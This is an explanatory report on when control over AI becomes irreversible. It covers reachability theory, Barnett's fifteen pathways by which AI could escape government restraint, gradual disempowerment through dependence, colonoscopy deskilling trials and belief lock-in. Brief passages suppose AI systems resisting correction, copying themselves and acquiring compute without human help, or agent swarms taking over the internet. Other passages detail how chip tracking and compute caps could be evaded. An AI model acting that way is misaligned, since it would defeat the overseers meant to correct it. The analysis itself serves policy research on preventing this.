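| Who could reverse it | Governments acting together | An authority with power over all users, or a company that can pay them | Developers, governments or whoever controls the AI; perhaps nobody |
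| At what price | Replacing fossil fuels and removing carbon, sometimes beyond the old level | Subsidies or conversion costs, which usually rise with adoption | From withdrawing one product to shutting down a power grid; perhaps no price is enough |
| Over what time | Years for some reefs, thousands of years for ice sheets | Hours for Sweden's roads, decades for leaded petrol | Unknown |
| Does it react to correction? | The climate has no strategy, but fossil fuel companies do | Yes, incumbents lobby and rivals adjust their prices | Yes, rivals may speed up and AI systems may resist |

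Climate scientists can put dates on the point of no return because they have equations for the system and a short list of interventions. Even so, van Zalinge and colleagues note that the standard methods of viability theory work only for models with a few variables, because the calculation becomes too large for a detailed climate model. Nobody has comparable equations for AI development, so there the definition is mainly useful for checking whether a claim specifies the outcome, the group, its interventions, the acceptable probability and the period.

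That is still useful because, as Stix and colleagues conclude in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the published definitions of loss of control vary too much for a clear common one to emerge.

### Disputed goals and rival models

The definition requires a desired outcome, and people may want different ones. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary committee of farmers and local officials who manage a lake. Phosphorus from the farms can fill the lake with algae. The committee sets a maximum for the phosphorus in the water, to protect the lake, and a minimum for the amount that flows in, to protect farming. In some states the water is still clear, but the farmers can no longer keep its phosphorus within the maximum, even with their greatest effort.

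Alvarez and colleagues list three ways out for such a committee. It can relax its goal, allow stronger measures or change the lake, which is usually the hardest. The counterparts in AI would be to settle for avoiding extinction instead of keeping full control, to give governments emergency powers over data centres, or to redesign AI systems so they are easier to correct.

If no state satisfies everyone, the committee has to negotiate before it can calculate anything. For example, someone who would accept only a permanent halt to AI development and someone who would accept only a future with AI's benefits have no acceptable outcome in common, so they can't share a point of no return, although each can have their own.

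When members also disagree about how the lake works, Alvarez and colleagues look for states from which the committee can keep the lake within its limits under every member's model. A group can fail this test even if every member sees a way to succeed. Suppose one expert believes that only more capable AI can solve alignment in time, and another believes that any more capable AI will be fatal. Continuing development can succeed under the first theory and stopping can succeed under the second, but no policy works under both.

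### An unclear present

People may not know which side of the boundary they are on. The driver on the desert road has to turn back by kilometre 35. If her fuel gauge could be wrong by 6 kilometres' worth of fuel in either direction, she has to turn back by kilometre 32 to be sure of reaching the station. If the gauge is accurate, the point of no return is still at kilometre 35, but she can't know that she could safely drive the last 3 kilometres.

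*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) addresses the same problem in robots that must avoid collisions using noisy sensors. A robot that trusts its best estimate may brake too late. As the estimate becomes less certain, the paper's method therefore enlarges the region the robot must avoid. It also accounts for how the uncertainty will change as the robot moves. In simulations, this nearly eliminated collisions, and the robots were less cautious than under equally safe methods that simply add a margin for uncertainty.

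The guarantee applies to each moment separately. A 99% chance of safety at each of 50 independent moments gives only a 61% chance of safety at all 50.

The same reasoning favours acting earlier when nobody is sure what the newest AI systems can do. It also means that better measurement can leave more time to act, just as an accurate gauge would have given the driver another 3 kilometres on the same fuel.

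### Interventions that do not exist yet

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay expected people's ability to avoid catastrophe to shrink until only a miracle would help. A reply argued the opposite, that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that in later years they will know more and be able to do more. Both can be true, since new interventions appear while old ones stop working.

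Suppose the existing ways of controlling AI will fail in 2032, and researchers have a 30% chance of finding a new one by 2035 that would work. In 2033, the best achievable probability of correcting AI is 30%. That is past the point of no return if we require a 50% chance, but not if we accept 25%. If the researchers succeed, the probability rises to nearly 100%, and correction is feasible by either standard.

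The 30% is the weak part of this calculation because nobody can precisely estimate the chance of an unknown invention. Leaving inventions out would make every deadline too early. Counting everything that is physically possible would mean there is never a point of no return, since someone could always, in principle, type the code of a safe superintelligence. Doyen and De Lara's framework excludes that possibility because a strategy must choose actions based on what people can observe, and nobody can observe which code to type.

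### Opponents who react

Unlike an ice sheet, a rival company or government might try to block efforts to avoid a point of no return. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers account for an opponent. In one example, two aircraft are unsafe if they come within five miles of each other. Engineers calculate every position from which the second aircraft could force this to happen despite the first pilot's best efforts. Those positions are effectively unsafe too, even if the aircraft are still far apart.

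An opponent can create a point of no return where there was none. In the ice equation, people who can hold p at −0.5 can always bring the ice back. If an opponent can add 0.15 to the p they choose, the lowest p they can guarantee is −0.35, and a boundary appears at about x = 0.43. The order of moves also matters. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) proves that the capture basin is never larger when the opponent can react to the people steering than when those people can react to the opponent.

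Planning for the worst possible opponent gives the earliest deadline, which is too early if the opponent is weak or does not exist. Rival developers certainly exist, but there is less evidence that AI systems would act as opponents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for most components of a loss of control, and concludes that governments can't rely on probabilistic risk assessment alone. This makes any definition that includes a probability harder to rely on, and is a reason to calculate the worst case as well as the likely one.

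Correction can also become infeasible even when no opponent is blocking it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that control can become difficult while shutdown is still possible. To intervene, people must be able to see what AI systems are doing, trace it to its source, find someone with the authority to act, and interrupt the dangerous part while essential services continue. These conditions help determine which interventions are available. For example, a government can count on switching off a data centre that runs its hospitals only if the hospitals can work without it.

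## What developments could put AI beyond government restraint?

Governments can use an intervention only under certain conditions. For example, a government can inspect every large data centre only if it knows where the chips are, and it can keep a dangerous model from existing only if it acts before someone trains one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments, or pathways, that could make such interventions impossible. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose policy team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His paper addresses the narrower question of whether the major governments could still restrain further frontier development if they came to believe it was unacceptably dangerous.

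### The regime Barnett assumes

Barnett's answer applies specifically to the regime proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that Barnett helped to write. Governments would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the cap, such as work on training equally capable models with less compute, and let rival governments check all of this.

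Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10²⁴ operations per training run and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the cap allows. The draft sets the cap this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

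People could keep using existing models. The regime is meant to prevent the training of what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous models. These include models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. The regime focuses on training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

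If this regime became impossible, governments would still have other tools. Courts could make a company pay for harm its model caused, and Barnett grants that his analysis is less useful to governments that rely on liability or on companies' own safety reports. Some limits don't need a chip registry. For example, OpenAI has installed monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built something similar.

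These tools cover fewer people, though. A company's rule binds only that company, and a court can't collect damages from an anonymous person who downloaded a model. Barnett also argues that, to be sure everyone complies, governments that only want to slow or steer AI need almost the same monitoring as those that want to halt it. So the regime matters most for limits that have to hold worldwide.

### Fifteen pathways

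Barnett sorts the pathways into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult | Almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ways to fool chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training cap | | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer |
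| Dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of models that can operate autonomously |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he attaches no dates or probabilities to them. They follow a pattern: people can change a policy or seize a chip if they accept the sacrifices involved, but they can't erase knowledge of an algorithm or recall a file that thousands have copied. By his ratings, ten of the 15 pathways are not in themselves points of no return for a government willing to make large enough sacrifices.

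### Chips that nobody can find

By most measures, AI chips are becoming easier to track. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI also found that the record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites this large are hard to hide.

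A training run, however, needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose the world buys the equivalent of 10 million H100s in one year and 25 million in the next. If the untracked share falls from 4% to 2%, the untracked number still rises from 400,000 to 500,000.

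Many AI chips have already evaded export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving.

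Controls on advanced chips still had gaps in late 2026. In October, US officials reportedly found weaknesses in Nvidia's checks against smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). A CBS News investigation then found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported. The US government is trying to close these gaps, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions and a new licence requirement for shipments to five countries. Prosecutions can also help undo some of the earlier losses, since catching a repeat smuggler can reveal where previous shipments went.

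*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored sites, keeping new chips from leaking out, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips becomes impossible first. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. How much these missing chips matter depends on how small a hidden site can be.

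Satellites can usually recognise a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. Below that size, detection gets much harder. The table adds how long each site would take to reach two possible caps, if its chips ran at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic:

| Hidden site | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling plant, 10 megawatts of power use | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
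| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 H100s | Two servers | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A site that looks like a hotel could break a compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, as in two other proposals, only sites big enough to notice could break it within a few years. But a high cap won't stop a dangerous model that needs less compute than that, so governments may have to choose between a cap they can enforce and one low enough to keep them safe.

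The 10,000-chip limit rests on a single test, in which a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state were actively hiding it.

New chips are much easier to control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed to make them, and three companies make the fast memory they use. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

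To keep chips trackable, Barnett recommends building in a location tracker that owners cannot switch off, so that a chip works only if its location can be verified. He would also have fewer chips sold directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power from cloud companies instead. He considers these burdens small, but a university or start-up might disagree, since it would have to rent from a few very large companies, some of which compete with it. Whoever runs the tracking system would also learn where every chip is and might be able to disable any of them.

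### Training spread over many small sites

The 16-chip limit assumes that small clusters stay weak. During ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they have to be close together and linked by very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for a while and then exchange much smaller updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods cut the traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more.

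A developer could divide a large training run among many sites, each too small to need monitoring. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute their own hardware, and warn that both make training harder to detect and shut down. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored data centre from a single point, but to stop a run spread across 500 sites in 30 countries, they would first have to find most of the sites.

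Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the limit on their size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might disguise it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* likewise treats distributed training as evasion that regulators can design against. Barnett's rating of "difficult" seems right to me only for the hardware, because governments can break up a network of sites but can't withdraw the published methods.

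### Cheaper training through better algorithms

Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, because their algorithms and training data improve. If a dangerous model currently needs 100 times the compute that an unmonitored site can supply, this progress will eventually close the gap:

years until the gap closes = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, the gap shrinks from 100 to 33 after one year and to 11 after two, and it closes after about 4.2 years. At 60-fold, it closes after about 1.1 years. Governments could respond by cutting the permitted size of unmonitored sites to a quarter, from 16 H100s to 4, but that gains less time the faster algorithms improve:

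| Yearly improvement | Time until a 100-fold gap closes | Time gained by quartering the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 4 months |

Training across many sites shortens these times further. If a developer links 100 unmonitored sites and loses three-quarters of their combined computing power to slow connections, the gap immediately falls from 100-fold to 4-fold. With 3-fold progress per year, it then closes in 1.3 years instead of 4.2.

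The estimates of progress are uncertain. The figure of 3 comes from a study of the years 2012–2023 that left out post-training, the later stages that now account for much of a model's ability. The figure of 60 comes from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) weights different levels of ability subjectively. Taking the median instead gives 16, and the post's overall estimate for the following year is about 20, with a range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with a range from 2 to 50. Across that range, the gap would close in 1.2 to 6.6 years.

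These rates may not apply to small sites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the most important improvements help more at larger scales, and that small models have progressed far more slowly than people assumed. This concern applies less to a site with 16 H100s, which could do about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

A better reason to expect slower progress is that some of the measured gains come from copying. Developers often save compute by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the copy kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the training compute. If the cap works, there will be no dangerous model to copy, so whoever builds the first one will have to do it without this shortcut.

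The first row of the table shows why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they call this "normally a bad idea". If limits on research held progress to 1.5-fold a year, the gap would last more than a decade. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them regularly and protect whistleblowers. This would intrude heavily on people who have done nothing wrong, and it would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves. Without such limits, a single consumer graphics chip might one day be enough to train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

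### Weights that nobody can prove deleted

Suppose a company trains a catastrophically dangerous model on 50,000 chips, realises the danger and decides to destroy the model. During training, many chips held copies of the weights, and engineers saved more. Inspectors could watch the staff wipe every disk and still not know whether someone had made a copy the week before. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

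Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model's weights an unsolved problem. Secure hardware and tamper-proof logs would help, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from a chip's physical signals, such as its power use. The developer is better placed to do this than any outsider. Even an honest company could not prove that the model was gone, so a rival government would have to plan for the possibility that it still existed.

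For a government that wants assurance that no such model exists, the point of no return is therefore the end of training. A government that would settle for preventing the model's use has more time, but it has to monitor the running of models as well as their training, including on clusters of only a few chips. Barnett thinks such monitoring may be prohibitively difficult.

If the developer or a thief publishes the weights, even that fallback mostly disappears. Nobody can recall the copies, and people can run them on unmonitored hardware with the safeguards removed. If only a small group has received the weights, the authorities might stop further spread, but they could never be sure they had. Barnett also judges that releasing dangerous systems would be almost impossible to reverse if those systems could obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help.

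Companies already publish very capable models. Barnett's examples from 2026 are Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4, both Chinese. The regime assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If so, no release has yet put AI beyond government restraint, but governments may have little time before one does. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading Chinese company was about six months behind the United States. If that gap persists and Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, then roughly six months after a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed American model, anyone could download a model with that ability. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months suggests that such an ability could appear soon.

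American companies can't stop dangerous capabilities from spreading just by keeping their weights secret, because other developers can train models on their models' outputs. Anthropic warns that if foreign companies do this and publish the resulting models, dangerous capabilities will spread "freely beyond any single government's control". Anthropic has a commercial reason to give this warning because it sells access to closed models, but it is still true that no single government could control the copies of a published model.

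Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and small companies can use it without depending on a large developer. For models well short of the dangerous level, those benefits may easily outweigh the risk. But a developer has to decide whether to publish before anyone knows what other people will manage to do with the weights, and can't reverse the decision if they do something terrible.

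### Refusal of inspection

Restraint also requires rivals to trust each other to comply. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) quotes his answer as a reason to develop better verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

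Military data centres are the hardest places to inspect. A government may refuse entry only to protect ordinary secrets, but its rivals will then suspect a hidden AI project. Barnett rates refusal as reversible because leaders can change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett considers a war between the United States and China much harder to recover from, since it would destroy diplomatic contacts and give both sides a reason to speed up AI development.

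Technical tools could reduce the trust required. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several stopgaps that would make it impractical to train AI on chips while still letting the chips answer users' questions. In one, inspectors recompute a data centre's outputs to check that nobody is smuggling training data out among them. The post's rough guess is that governments could install such measures in about a year, and that developers would need at least another year to get around them, unless AI was already doing the research very quickly. If that is right, governments do not need to perfect verification before they begin slowing training.

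Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement would have serious drawbacks. Inspections could leak secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this persuasive. Others have more reason to share Hanson's fear of a central authority strong enough to stop the world's values from changing.

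### How one failure leads to another

Barnett's paper includes a table showing which pathways cause or worsen others. In one chain, someone finds a way to fool the chip monitors, so governments stop trusting inspections and refuse to take part. Without inspections, the limits on research fail. Algorithms then improve until somebody can train a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware.

The first two steps are reversible, the third is difficult to reverse, and the last two are almost impossible to reverse. A government that repairs the monitoring a year later can resume inspections, but it does not return to the position it was in before.

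A short lapse in research limits could bring the deadline much closer. With the earlier numbers, a gap of 100 would close after 11.4 years if the limits held progress to 1.5-fold a year. After two years, the gap would be 44. If the limits then failed for one year and algorithms improved 10-fold, the gap would be 4.4 when governments restored the limits. It would close 3.7 years later, or 6.7 years after the start, almost five years earlier than if the limits had held.

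In another chain of events, smuggling causes governments to lose track of existing chips, and a group uses some of them to train a dangerous model in secret. The model's weights then leak to the public. If the model can do AI research, anyone who has it can continue the work that the limits were meant to prevent, so limits on human researchers achieve very little. The resulting algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train the next dangerous model.

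Barnett concludes that governments should track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring and start talking to their rivals now, partly because he expects no reliable indicator before a threshold is crossed. The chains give a more specific reason to begin with the reversible pathways. Rebuilding trust in inspections is easy compared with containing a leaked model, but it helps only if governments do it before the later steps in a chain happen.

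## Could dependence on AI make it impossible to turn back?

Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse. He thinks a government can still switch off systems that its economy relies on if it accepts the losses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a worse possibility, in which people keep the formal right to decide but slowly lose the means to make their decisions count. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and no single event would mark the change.

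### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument starts with two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also run on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long. A government that ruins its workers collects less tax, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

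If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments no longer need people's labor, and people have less influence over them as consumers and voters. People who earn less have less to spend, and voters struggle to judge policies that only AI systems understand. AI can also follow bad incentives more efficiently, such as the incentive to make a product addictive. The damage then spreads to politics, because richer companies can buy political influence and use it to become richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

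A long general strike would bankrupt a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. If 90% of its revenue came from AI companies thirty years later, it could survive the same strike. Citizens would still vote, but they would have lost their main way of punishing a government that ignores the result. Oil states are a partial precedent, since governments funded by oil are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, is a well-known exception.

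The main question is whether governments treat people well because they need them. Pensioners are a counterexample, because they mostly don't work but have a lot of political power. A defender of the claim could reply that pensioners live among working relatives whom the state does need, and that nobody has seen a country where almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

Each step toward dependence on AI can make sense to the person who takes it. Hila models a small version of this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person saves time by accepting AI's answers unchecked, whatever others do, but everyone would be better off if everyone checked, because shared standards of evidence would survive. Professional rules that require checking could change the outcome, so people can escape the dilemma as long as some institution can still enforce such rules.

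### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. People usually classify these disruptions as social harms rather than threats to human survival.

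A hypothetical hospital shows how this works on a small scale. At first its staff can treat patients for ten days without AI, but they lose one day of that reserve each year. A three-day outage would be a nuisance in the fifth year but would overwhelm them in the eighth. If rebuilding the reserve takes two years, their last chance to prepare for the eighth-year outage was in the sixth year, when everything still worked, though an inquiry would probably blame the outage itself.

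Kasirzadeh expects an eventual collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might keep working smoothly, but for somebody or something else. Neither gives a date or a threshold. Kasirzadeh explicitly leaves the critical thresholds to other work, so the accumulative hypothesis can't yet be used to judge how much damage is too much.

### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026) propose a threshold in *The enrichment paradox*. Their model tracks people's skill, H, and the share of the work they hand over to AI, D, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

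dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate β when AI does the work. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when they see others delegating.

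As long as K is below 1, fully skilled people who never delegate stay that way. People with no skill who delegate everything also stay that way. Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with random variation between them, and found that better AI pushes more of them from the first state into the second:

| AI ability (K) | Average human skill (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
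| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply at a K of about 0.85. Changing the model's other settings moves this threshold only between 0.82 and 0.92.

Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their equation doesn't support this. If everyone stops using AI, skill returns very slowly at first, at a rate of αε, then faster as people improve. With α at 0.5 a year, people with no skill would get back to half of full skill in about nine years. It would take 100 years if skill kept returning at the starting rate.

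The harder part is getting people to stop delegating while AI is better at the job than they are. In this model, if people learn and forget at equal rates and still hand over half of the work, their skill settles at about 10%. If they hand over a fifth, it settles at about 75%. People would therefore recover little skill unless they took back most of the work. Getting them to do that probably takes an authority that can bind everyone, as with Sweden's roads.

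Prevention helps less than the paper's headline figure suggests. When K is 0.9, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill, but that only raises skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Raising the share to 40% brings skill to 0.53. AI breakdowns have a similar effect because they force people to practise. Skill rises from 0.13 when AI is perfectly reliable to 0.35 when it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

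The threshold comes from the model's equations. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed it and call it a hypothesis. They set the forgetting rate separately for students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation, using one measurement for each, so the good fit in those cases doesn't test the model. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they used internet access as a stand-in for delegation and acknowledge that this can't establish a cause.

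Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI system's benchmark scores by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If this ratio is the right measure, the model predicts that professions that rely on AI should already be losing most of their skill.

### Doctors who went back to working alone

The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

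Researchers compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

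Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the patients may have changed between the two periods, and centres with AI may have used it more for some kinds of patient than others. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also objected to the word "deskilling", because doctors with a reliable assistant may practise spotting growths less and attend more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should test whether the effect is real.

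A Norwegian trial has since done much of that. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

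| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Once the doctors no longer had it, neither group's performance differed significantly from before they used it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original level, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

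The two studies measured different things, all larger polyps in Norway and adenomas of any size in Poland. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. And AI never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may not have come to rely on it. Still, the Norwegian study has the stronger design, and it shows no collapse in skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

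Students may be more vulnerable than experienced doctors. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 during four practice sessions scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss. This problem differs from forgetting, because the students had hardly learned the material.

### What a person forgets and what a profession loses

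These studies measure individuals, who can usually relearn a skill from colleagues who still have it. A profession loses a skill permanently only when nobody is left to teach it.

Suppose that doctors work for 40 years and retire at a steady rate, and that hospitals stop teaching colonoscopy without AI in 2026. Half of the doctors who learned to work without AI will still be practicing in 2046, and tests that year might find no decline in their skills. If restarting the training requires at least a tenth of the doctors who originally learned this way, the point of no return comes in 2062, and it could pass without any doctor forgetting how to do the procedure.

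Conversely, most people in a country can lose a skill without lasting harm if a few schools keep teaching it. Park and colleagues model the difference between individuals and institutions by varying ε, the ability to relearn a skill from nothing. Recovery takes 28 units of time with a value they think suits individuals, and 78 with one they think suits institutions. They conclude that governments should protect training programmes, written records and apprenticeships. This would cost much less than making everyone practise.

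*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the idea to government. As officials hand more decisions to AI, the analysts who could challenge those decisions move to other work or leave, and rebuilding their departments competes for funding with the latest crisis. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15–20 years, or after 25–35 years if citizens get formal ways to contest AI decisions. The mechanism is plausible, but these figures come from a simulation of an imagined future and are very weak evidence about any real government.

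### When everyone consults the same AI

People could also lose the ability to notice that they are wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people estimating an unknown quantity. Each person takes measurements and consults an AI that has learned from everyone's current opinions. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

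The group has N members, including the AI. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means full trust. The group becomes certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, one AI and a trust of 0.1 each way, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the critical value. Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies the weight of old opinions by this number. At 1.1, that weight grows about 117-fold in 50 trips, and early errors outweigh new measurements. At 0.9, it shrinks to less than 1% of its original value in 50 trips, and the group finds the truth.

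For 100 million users, a trust of 0.0001 each way would be critical. Qiu and colleagues warn against reading the formula this way, because people and AI systems may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other and that the AI learns only from them. The second assumption fails for questions with checkable answers, since developers can train AI on the results of running code or experiments, but it is more realistic for moral and political questions.

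Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four political and social topics taken from Reddit. Another copy played a trusted authority that summarised everyone's views. After 200 rounds nearly all had converged, and on every topic they ended near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority. A single model also played all the parts, so its own tendencies could explain some of the result.

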